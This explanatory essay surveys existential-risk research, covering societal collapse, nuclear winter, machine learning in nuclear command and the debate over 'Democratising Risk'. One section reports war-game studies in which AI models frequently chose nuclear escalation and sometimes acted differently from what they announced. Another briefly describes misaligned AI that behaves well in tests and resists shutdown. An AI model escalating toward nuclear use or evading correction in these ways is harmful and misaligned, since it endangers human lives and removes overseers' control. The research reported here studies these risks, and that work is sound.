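Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse than earlier ones. The world holds around 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads, so a failing state could do harm far beyond its borders. People have also become more dependent on the systems that might fail. The average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day for all purposes, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. More than half of humanity lives in cities, and three grains supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. A Roman town-dweller might have returned to farming, but few modern city-dwellers would have the land or skill to do so.

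Reviews of Kemp's book were mostly favourable. Publishers Weekly's *Goliath's Curse* called it "brilliant and unnerving". Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare* admired the research but said that Kemp tends to repeat his argument. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) called the book an "all-encompassing grand narrative" and noted that nearly everyone who lived in the past 5,000 years is missing from the historical record. Kemp himself complains in his introduction of a "1 per cent view of history" and proposes to write a people's history instead. But if ordinary people left little evidence, claims that they gained from a collapse are as hard to check as claims that they suffered.

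### Learning from the past in a connected world

In his BBC article, Kemp wrote that it was unclear whether today's world system would follow the pattern he and his colleagues had found in single states. He is bolder in the book, calling the modern world "simply an intensification of the past". People still compete for status, states still race to arm themselves, and most food still comes from a few kinds of grass. On this view, history shows how societies become vulnerable even though the shocks are new.

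The choice of cases can easily distort the lessons drawn from past collapses. Kemp points out that Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* covers five past societies, four of them small and isolated. Kemp finds the Late Bronze Age more relevant because several states around the eastern Mediterranean traded with one another and collapsed together in under a century.

Studies of collapse also need to compare societies that collapsed with societies that survived. If 40 of 50 collapsed societies were very unequal, but so were 40 of 50 that survived the same period, the comparison would give little reason to blame inequality. Roman makes a related objection to explanations that rest on a single event. The Minoans had lived through earthquakes before their fall, and Rome had fought off many invaders, so a disaster shortly before a collapse cannot by itself explain why the society failed that time. MOROS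 avoids part of this problem by including states that lasted for centuries, but it does not yet record why each one ended. Kemp plans to add the causes and to separate true collapses from changes of ruler.

Until then, applying the figures to modern states is risky. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a constant 1 in 326 chance of ending each year, the probability that at least one would end within a century would be about 94%. But many of the "ends" in MOROS were coups or new constitutions, and a nuclear arsenal might stay secure through either. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had tens of thousands of warheads and none exploded, but that is only one case, and the breakup was unusually peaceful.

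There is even less historical evidence about what would follow a worldwide collapse, because there has never been one. Past societies that recovered usually had help from places that had not fallen. Mycenaean Greece lost its writing, and the Greeks later adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The eastern Roman Empire preserved much that the west had lost. Nobody rebuilt Cahokia, though its people's descendants lived on elsewhere. The survivors of a global collapse would have libraries and scrap metal that no Bronze Age village had, but no intact neighbours to trade with or learn from.

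## Surveys and technical analysis of nuclear risk

Past societies often recovered with help from places that had not fallen. A large nuclear war might leave no such places because of nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot could block much of the sunlight for up to a decade and ruin harvests worldwide, including in countries that took no part in the war.

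Scientists disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), by CSER's Paul Ingram, cites a 2022 estimate that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that a smaller war between India and Pakistan would probably not cool the whole planet. Ingram points to the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke rose as high as 23 kilometres and remained in the stratosphere for more than eight months. The fires show that soot can reach the stratosphere and stay there, but they do not show how much soot a bombed city would produce.

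### A survey on nuclear winter

On 25 January 2023 Ingram surveyed 3,000 people, half in the UK and half in the US, through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. In each country, 750 people answered questions about nuclear winter and then spent a minute looking at two graphics about its likely effects. The other 750 skipped this part.

All respondents then read two invented news reports. In the first, Ukraine fires 40 missiles deep into Russia. In the second, Russia explodes three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and at least 15,000 people die. They rated five possible responses, from a ceasefire ultimatum to a nuclear strike on Russia.

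Few people said they knew much about nuclear winter. In the UK, 5.4% reported good knowledge from the debates of the 1980s, 3.2% from recent media and culture, and 1.6% from recent research. In the US, the figures were 9.1%, 7.5% and 5.2%. These percentages leave out people who had heard of nuclear winter but knew little about it, so they do not show how many had never heard of it.

| Group | Support for a nuclear strike without the graphics | Support after seeing the graphics |
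|---|---|---|
| UK, all respondents | 20.9% (157 of 750) | 18.0% (135 of 750) |
| US, all respondents | 21.1% (158 of 750) | 17.5% (131 of 750) |
| UK, Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% |
| US, Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% |

Support was about a seventh lower in the UK and a sixth lower in the US among people who had seen the graphics. Ingram describes his results as statistically significant at the 95% level, but neither country's difference reaches that level on its own in a standard test. If the graphics had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time in the UK and 8% in the US. For the two countries combined, the figure is about 2%, which is reasonable evidence of a small effect.

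Democrats accounted for the whole difference among Americans. Among Democrats, 96 people supported a strike without seeing the graphics and 66 did after seeing them, while among all other Americans the numbers were 62 and 65. Such patterns can appear by chance when a researcher compares several groups, so confirming this one would take another survey.

If participants were randomly assigned to see the graphics, the experiment shows that information about nuclear winter can change what people say a few minutes later, but not whether the effect would last a week or survive days of news about real deaths and a government arguing for retaliation. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. A president, not the public, would decide whether to retaliate, and would have minutes to do so, with advisers in the room and perhaps intelligence about a second strike.

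Ingram argues that nuclear use would be less likely if the public and politicians were better informed. A leader who knew about nuclear winter might well hold back from retaliating, but an enemy who expected that restraint might be more willing to strike first.

### Machine learning around nuclear weapons

*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) examines how machine learning could make the computers that inform nuclear decisions less reliable. Leaders depend heavily on these computers when they have only minutes to decide. The chapter followed a CSER workshop in September 2018 and appeared in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

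Most earlier work had examined what would happen if states used AI in the systems that launch and carry nuclear weapons. Avin and Amadae thought states already guarded these core systems fairly well, so they focused on the less protected systems and people around them.

| Function | How machine learning could add risk |
|---|---|
| Warning | An enemy could craft an image that software reliably misreads, so that it reports a false threat or misses a real one. |
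| Command | An attacker could tamper with the simulators that planners use, or mislead officials with faked videos and messages written for each of them. |
| Delivery | Automated tools could help an enemy find flaws in a weapon's components, or pick out the contractors who build and maintain it. |

Engineers cannot inspect what a trained model has learned the way they can read the rules in an ordinary program. Machine learning also tends to need many sources of data, and each connection gives an attacker another way into the system.

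Avin and Amadae paid particular attention to "entangled" systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A satellite of this kind could help turn a conventional war into a nuclear one:

1. Country B uses one satellite both to guide its army and to watch for missile launches. Its engineers treat the satellite as conventional equipment, so they check its security less strictly, and they install machine learning to sort its images.
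2. Country A, which is fighting B with conventional weapons, uses automated tools to find a flaw in the satellite's software.
3. A disables the satellite to blind B's army. It does not know that the satellite also has a nuclear role.
4. B can no longer see all of A's missiles and suspects that A is preparing a nuclear attack.
5. B fears that it will lose its own nuclear weapons and considers using them first.

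The chain could break at several points. For example, B might have other sensors that show no launch, which is why the chapter recommends having several kinds. Avin and Amadae also admit that it is hard to trace a full path from a breach in a peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. Escalation also stopped in a recent war. According to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, which ended without nuclear use.

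Avin and Amadae advised states to keep machine learning out of nuclear warning and command, to protect entangled systems as if they were nuclear, and to agree not to hack one another's nuclear forces. They doubted that a state could deter cyberattacks by threatening nuclear retaliation, because it might blame the wrong country.

A complete ban would also have drawbacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might make early warning more accurate and prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when a Soviet system reported a nonexistent American attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues for judging each use separately, and rates the risk as lower where people have time to review the output and can isolate a failure. Software that sorts satellite images might meet those conditions in peacetime but not in a crisis.

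Kimball reports that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI into their nuclear and conventional command systems, despite advice to keep machine learning out of nuclear command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. But Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions, no agreed limits on how they may use AI, and no active talks on enforcement. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the American and Chinese presidents' 2024 joint statement on human control "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway.

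In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026). No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

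### AI models in simulated crises

Avin and Amadae wrote before chatbots could give military advice. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that armed forces already use chatbots to advise human strategists.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

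Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games, and actual use was also common. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, when the game's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

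GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

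The two designs could explain much of the difference. Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns, and every game ended with a winner. Jensen and colleagues' models advised a state once and were never given the result. Neither study gave human players the same task, so neither can show whether the models are more aggressive than people would be.

The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

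Users can make a model more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) instructed a small model to consider de-escalation before it acted, and its average escalation score fell by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by 48%. They take this as a reason not to restrict such models in national security. But a different instruction might increase escalation, and an official in a hurry may not know how a colleague set up the model.

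Amadae told the University of Cambridge that leaders with about 15 minutes to decide might default to AI, and that some systems tend to favour rapid escalation. Payne's results with deadlines support her concern. The newer benchmark suggests that a leader who asked a model the same question twice might get different advice. Companies have since released new models, so the exact rates are out of date.

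### The Stepping Stones approach

Ingram ran the British American Security Information Council, a think tank on nuclear policy, from 2007 to 2019, and then helped the Swedish Foreign Ministry develop the Stepping Stones approach, according to the European Leadership Network's *Paul Ingram*. The approach begins with modest measures that states could take immediately, and uses each to build momentum for further disarmament. For example, two rivals that refuse to scrap any warheads might still agree to warn each other before missile tests.

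The approach became the programme of the Stockholm Initiative, which ministers from 16 countries without nuclear weapons launched in June 2019. They adopted the stepping stones in Berlin in February 2020. According to the Government of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament*, the proposals include reducing the danger of accidental use, giving nuclear weapons a smaller role in military doctrine, and improving ways to verify disarmament.

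The group submitted its proposals to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and the nuclear states that joined have promised to pursue disarmament. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and the conference ended without agreement. *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* (Paul and Ingram, 2023) describes three meetings between May 2022 and January 2023 where participants considered, among other things, which stepping stones still held promise.

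The initiative survives, now with 14 members, and in 2024 it called the stepping stones "central and valid". But the next review conference failed on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to do so, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Many blamed a dispute over a reference to Iran. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks this explanation hides the weakness of the draft, and IPS (2026) notes that the final version had already softened the nuclear states' disarmament duties.

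Small steps such as a hotline are still possible after a failed conference, because two states can set one up on their own, whereas any of the conference's 190 members could have blocked its final text. However, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and Kimball says the US government has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a replacement. Ingram's approach depends on nuclear states taking easy steps even when they refuse hard ones, but so far they have taken few steps of either kind.

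### The 2026 textbook and the case for informed citizens

In May 2026, CSER launched a free textbook, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*. It covers the history and effects of nuclear weapons, theories of deterrence, the organisations that build and run the arsenals, treaties and alliances, and nuclear war in popular culture. The University of Helsinki published the book and offers an open online course based on it.

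Amadae justifies the book by arguing that citizens pay for nuclear weapons and would suffer if anyone used them, so they should understand the costs and strategy well enough to demand openness from their governments. Her example is Finland, which long opposed nuclear weapons. Opinion shifted after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Alexander Stubb was open to nuclear sharing while campaigning for president.

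Ingram's survey supports part of this argument, since few people felt well informed about nuclear winter. It also suggests that a short lesson changes few minds, though a full course might do more. Better knowledge would not necessarily turn people against nuclear weapons, since many Finns became more open to them after learning how a nuclear-armed neighbour could behave.

### The dispute over nuclear sharing

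Under nuclear sharing, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in allied countries, whose aircraft could drop them in a war. Germany and the Netherlands, both members of the Stockholm Initiative, are widely thought to host such bombs. Amadae says that Britain is in the "driver's seat" of nuclear proliferation in Europe because it has brought back air-dropped nuclear bombs with the American B61-12. She argues that this may violate the NPT and that it suggests to other countries that they should have nuclear weapons or nuclear sharing too.

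The treaty forbids nuclear states from transferring their weapons, or control over them, to anyone. NATO governments reply that the United States keeps control of the bombs and that sharing began before the treaty.

Christopher Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the US State Department in Donald Trump's first administration, defended nuclear deterrence at a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) seminar with Amadae and Ingram on the panel. CSER's *Strategic Stability and Management of Catastrophic Risk in a Highly Competitive World* reports his view that deterrence will last for the foreseeable future and makes war between great powers less likely, and that disarmament can resume once relations between them improve. He considered it irresponsible to wish away the aims of powerful states.

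Ford was speaking about deterrence in general, but his argument implies that removing the shared bombs while Russia is threatening its neighbours could make an attack more likely. Sharing may also reassure allies that might otherwise build their own weapons. Germany and the Netherlands have not built any, but neither have most countries without American bombs, so their restraint is weak evidence that sharing works. Some German and Polish politicians have shown interest in hosting warheads, which fits both Amadae's fear that the practice will spread and Ford's view that states seek protection when they feel threatened.

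Ford's general defence of deterrence does not deal with the risk of misreading that Avin and Amadae described. The aircraft that Britain plans to buy for this role can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. In a war, Russian commanders who saw one take off would have to guess which kind it was carrying.

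## Ethical and political arguments, and the difference from Oxford and the Bay Area

The argument in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) resembles Amadae's case for informed citizens, but it concerns existential risk as a whole. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, asked who should decide which futures are worth protecting and criticised a set of ideas that came largely from Oxford. They later revised the paper for a book on the field (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

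### The Oxford position

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In 2013 he described four ways to lose that potential. Humanity could die out early, stop progressing for good, develop in a permanently flawed way, or reach technological maturity and then ruin what it had built. Technological maturity means roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines existential risk more simply in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

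Both definitions owe much to Derek Parfit, who also taught himself philosophy at Oxford. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains his best-known comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because the survivors of the first war might rebuild and humanity might still have a very long history.

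Nick Beckstead tried to estimate how long. He assumed at least a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it then lasts for 100 trillion. The expected future is therefore at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years

Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. One low estimate of the number of future people, which assumes humanity never leaves Earth, is 10<sup>16</sup>. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. Bostrom has also considered futures with 10<sup>58</sup> simulated minds. He concluded that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" would be worth more than saving a billion lives.

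Ord ranks dangers by probability. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, which Hazel (2020), in *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, compares to the roll of a die. He estimates the risk at one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, AI and engineered pandemics deserve attention first, unless the smaller risks are much easier to reduce. Ord also counts some disasters as "risk factors" that make an existential catastrophe more likely, so nuclear war may matter more than its own figure suggests.

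Researchers at Oxford also warned against trusting such numbers too much. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a physicist calculates a one in a billion chance that a particle collider will destroy the Earth. If one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the argument is mistaken, the real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicist's figure. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Arguments that a danger is large can also contain mistakes, so they require the same caution.

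### The Bay Area's focus on misaligned AI

Many people in the Bay Area organisations accept this reasoning, but they apply it mainly to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people. They train these systems instead of writing out every rule, so they cannot be sure what aims a system has acquired. A system with the wrong aims might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. If it could also prevent people from switching it off, they might never be able to correct it.

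Most of these researchers therefore look for technical solutions, such as better training methods, tools that show what happens inside a model, and controls that limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Nearly all of this work reduces the hazard in the disaster formula. Some people have lost confidence in technical work alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on the mathematics of safe AI, but since 2024 it has mainly campaigned for an international halt to the most advanced development.

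Much of the money also came from the Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp added up grants from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. By December 2021 it had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. AI work received 59% of the total, though some of those grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

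### What Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the ideas on which the field was founded the "techno-utopian approach". They describe it as an ideal type, so a writer can belong to it without holding every part. It rests on three beliefs:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should explore new forms of life, such as biologically enhanced humans or minds that run on computers, because these could be better than human life today.
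- Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total amount of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. Adding happy people therefore makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-run future.

Together these beliefs make a future full of happy digital minds enormously valuable, and its loss an enormous tragedy. Each belief is open to dispute. Total utilitarianism, for example, leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If 10 billion people each have a well-being of 90, the total is 900 billion. If a trillion people have lives barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, the total is 1,000 billion, so the second world is better by this measure. Ranking worlds by average well-being avoids this result but leads to others just as strange. For example, adding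 a billion people in slightly milder agony to a world with one person in agony would count as an improvement.

Cremer and Kemp object most to treating a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree.

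Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these views are unrepresentative is mostly indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 people who responded to a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures show that the views are uncommon among philosophers and that transhumanists were an unusual group, but not what most of the world thinks about the far future. Cremer and Kemp call for more surveys. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be true, but consider it risky to depend on one when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

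Ord's definition seems to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people have to know what their potential is before they can tell what threatens it. A ban on advanced AI, for example, would make the future safer in one person's view and destroy most of its promise in another's. Ord could answer that almost everyone can agree to prevent extinction in the meantime. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but they don't think the same agreement extends to stagnation or many of the other outcomes the definition covers.

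Cremer and Kemp also object to using expected value when the probabilities are little more than guesses. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you by magic with 10<sup>18</sup> happy days. Even if you think the chance he can do it is only one in 10<sup>15</sup>, the expected return is 1,000 happy days, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. They suggest a plausibility threshold, below which researchers would set speculative dangers aside. John Halstead, commenting on the paper online, pointed out that a simple threshold might also rule out voting, since a single vote often has less than a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election. He added that Bostrom and others whom the paper criticises had been among the first to discuss the problem.

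### The dangers of acting on these ideas

A response to a danger can cause harm of its own, which disaster researchers call response risk. Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to it. They cite estimates that natural hazards have at most about a 0.05% chance of causing extinction in a century. Nearly all of the risk in Ord's one-in-six estimate therefore comes from things people do or build. Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers so seldom discuss stopping the most dangerous technologies.

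Many researchers prefer differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For instance, a government might pay for better vaccines before it allows wider work on modified viruses. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will be safe. They think bans can work, and cite a 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research. But weather modification had limited military value, so states gave up much less than they would by stopping AI development.

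Their main example of a dangerous remedy comes from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019). He imagined a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city, and argued that civilisation might then survive only with constant surveillance, preventive policing and effective global governance. In one version, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. If one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, and the system caught all of them but also flagged one in every 1,000 innocent people, then in a population of 8 billion it would find 800 dangerous people and falsely accuse about 8 million others.

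Cremer and Kemp fear that a government could use such an argument to take emergency powers and keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and much of the surveillance that followed lasted for years. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to order a nuclear strike. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after researchers allowed for the size of the disaster. That may be partly because governments that seize extra powers are also bad at organising relief.

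### Their proposals

Cremer and Kemp want to separate questions that the field usually combines. They leave it to scientific research to determine how likely a catastrophe is and whether it could kill everyone, and treat why extinction would be bad and what kind of society people should want as ethical questions. A team could then estimate the deaths from a pandemic without first deciding whether digital minds matter. The distinction would also prevent a mistake in the press, which has often reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it includes outcomes that people would survive.

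They ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to adopt newer methods from climate science and disaster research. They also want the field to include people from more countries, professions and schools of thought. Finally, they want researchers to put their policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear from experts and discuss what to do. An assembly might, for example, learn about the benefits and dangers of a new technology and then say whether the risk is acceptable.

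They give three reasons for involving the public: the future belongs to everyone, varied groups often make better judgements than uniform ones, and voters are unlikely to approve a plan that might kill them. Paul Ingram's nuclear survey gives some support to the third. Only about a fifth of respondents backed a nuclear strike, even in a hypothetical scenario where Russia had already used nuclear weapons.

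The claim about better judgement depends on whether people share a bias. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of choosing the safer of two policies and decide independently, a majority will choose it about 84% of the time. If a shared bias reduces each person's chance to 45%, a majority will choose it only about 16% of the time. A commenter on the paper made this objection about voters in general. It applies equally to a small group of experts who went to the same universities and read the same books.

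### Pressure from colleagues and funders

When the paper came out, Cremer (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA is effective altruism) that it was the most emotionally draining paper she and Kemp had ever written. They had sent drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to disagree, and the published text was version 28. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

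According to Cremer, some people tried to stop publication, mainly because they feared offending major donors. Senior scholars told the authors privately that they or their institutions might lose money from funders such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised leading effective altruists. She did not know whether the fear was justified, but several funders replied publicly that it was not. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the movement, offered to help pay for critical research. Another commenter wrote that whoever gave the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

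Both accounts could be true, because a donor can discourage criticism without making a threat. If a researcher with a £200,000 grant thinks an article has a 10% chance of costing them another of the same size, publishing it has an expected cost of £20,000. They may write about something else instead, and the donor will never know. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at two centres that depended on gifts, did publish their paper. This shows that criticism was possible, but not how many people decided against it.

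The argument about donors applies to Cambridge as well. Cremer and Kemp list more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy to FHI, and note that Tallinn co-founded CSER and that Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. Cremer wanted large funders broken up and more grant decisions made from the bottom up. Having more funders would make it less risky to offend any one of them, but only if they did not all take the same advice. She later said, in a passage quoted in *How democratic is effective altruism really*, that she had been "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt her suggestions, although they had held an essay competition for criticism of the movement.

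Kemp began the paper with Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of longtermism, and Cremer joined in December 2020. She says she and Kemp parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content. Some readers thought they should have disclosed Torres's involvement. Cremer answered that the hostile reactions she described came from people who did not know Torres had worked on the first draft. Her account of the pressure still gives only one side, and she did not name the people involved.

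### Replies to the critique

Many readers answered that the case for reducing existential risk does not need transhumanism or total utilitarianism. Hear This Idea gives several other reasons: extinction would kill billions of people, many of them in pain; it would end art and science; and it would betray earlier generations who worked in the hope that others would benefit. A commenter on Cremer's post imagined someone who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives future people 1% of the weight of people today. If each person lives for 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live in that time, and together they would count as much as 100 billion people today, more than 12 times the present population.

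Someone who cared only about people now alive would still have a strong reason to act if the risk of extinction were large. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million of them in expectation. But a project that cut it by only one in a billion would save eight, and many ordinary charities could do better. The philosophical assumptions therefore matter most for expensive projects with a tiny chance of success. They also matter for outcomes other than extinction, since a person who wants humanity to survive may not mind if it never colonises space.

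Critics also said that the paper named few concrete errors. A commenter who goes by Rubi complained that it asserted problems without answering obvious counterarguments, such as the case for differential technological development. Another argued that countries would not give up useful technology unless some international authority made them, which is hard to combine with the paper's distrust of global power. Cremer replied that she and Kemp had set out to list unanswered questions, much as a research agenda does, and that no other paper in the field had to answer every objection. Her reply is reasonable for a research agenda, but a reader deciding whether to ban a technology or delay it needs a comparison of the two options.

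Several readers thought the paper had misread Bostrom, who presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and discussed how a surveillance state might go wrong. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had repeated the idea in popular articles and interviews. Bostrom's argument is conditional, so it is not a recommendation for such surveillance today. Cremer's reply is about how officials might use the argument, whatever Bostrom intended.

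A harder objection to the proposals is that people not yet born cannot sit in a citizens' assembly. Rubi thought the paper should have discussed this, and another commenter expected an assembly to spend less than current donors do on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Kemp and Cremer point to climate assemblies that recommended strong action as evidence that ordinary people will make sacrifices for the future. However, the members of those assemblies could expect to live to see some of the harm from warming. A better test would be to ask an assembly to pay for protection against something unlikely to happen for 200 years.

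### Representing future people

One possible answer is to appoint someone to speak for future generations. In 2018 Natalie Jones and two colleagues in Cambridge compared such institutions in several countries. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. Israel's parliament had one too, but let the post lapse after a single term. Future people cannot vote to keep their representative, so the present government can easily abolish a body that annoys it.

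An assembly could also reserve, say, 20 of its 100 seats for members instructed to argue for people born after 2100. A project that would mostly help those people could then pass with 60 votes even if only 40 of the other 80 members supported it. But the 20 members would have to guess what future people will want, and a transhumanist and a farmer might guess very differently.

In his climate research, Kemp has continued to call for public involvement. In their reply to Bhowmik, Kemp and colleagues repeat a proposal from *Climate Endgame* to use assessments of catastrophic risk in open public deliberation, which they think is fairer and protects against abuse. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) again argue that extreme climate risks should be assessed and governed legitimately and democratically.

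### The politics of "existential security"

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humanity, whereas national security policy protects a state. In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson of CSER and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds welcomed Sears's attempt to think clearly about security but worried about where it might lead.

Hobson and Corry start from securitisation, a theory that Sears also used. It holds that when a leader persuades people that something threatens the survival of a thing they value, people may accept measures they would normally reject, such as censorship or detention without trial. Sears treated this pattern as the same whether the threat is to a country or to the whole species. Hobson and Corry think the difference matters in several ways.

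One ethical and political question is who counts as humanity. European empires often claimed to act for civilisation while treating many of their subjects as less than fully human. Talk of one endangered humanity can also hide that some people cause far more of the danger than others, and that some would suffer far more from it. For example, a low-lying country might lose much of its land to warming it did little to cause, and a policy aimed only at the survival of the species would have no reason to compensate it.

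Moving from threats to risks could also extend emergency measures almost without limit. A threat has a fairly direct cause, such as a terrorist who has obtained a virus, while a risk includes the conditions that might produce a threat, such as the spread of biological knowledge. The police can arrest the terrorist, but to remove the risk they might have to watch every biology student. States would carry out such a policy with their existing armies, spies and hierarchies, so Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

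They base this warning on history and theory, because no state has yet adopted existential security as Sears described it. They also leave open what governments should do when a real emergency leaves no time for public debate. A country that discovered an engineered pandemic might have to close its borders within hours. The argument is a good reason to set limits and expiry dates for emergency powers in advance, but it does not show that governments can do without emergency powers.

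### Existential Hope

SJ Beard's career complicates the contrast between Oxford and Cambridge. Beard calls Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* their favourite book, wrote a doctoral thesis on part of it at Oxford, and worked briefly at FHI before moving to CSER. In *Existential Hope* (2025), Beard argues that people can deal with existential danger if they stop feeling powerless as individuals and work together. One chapter is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place".

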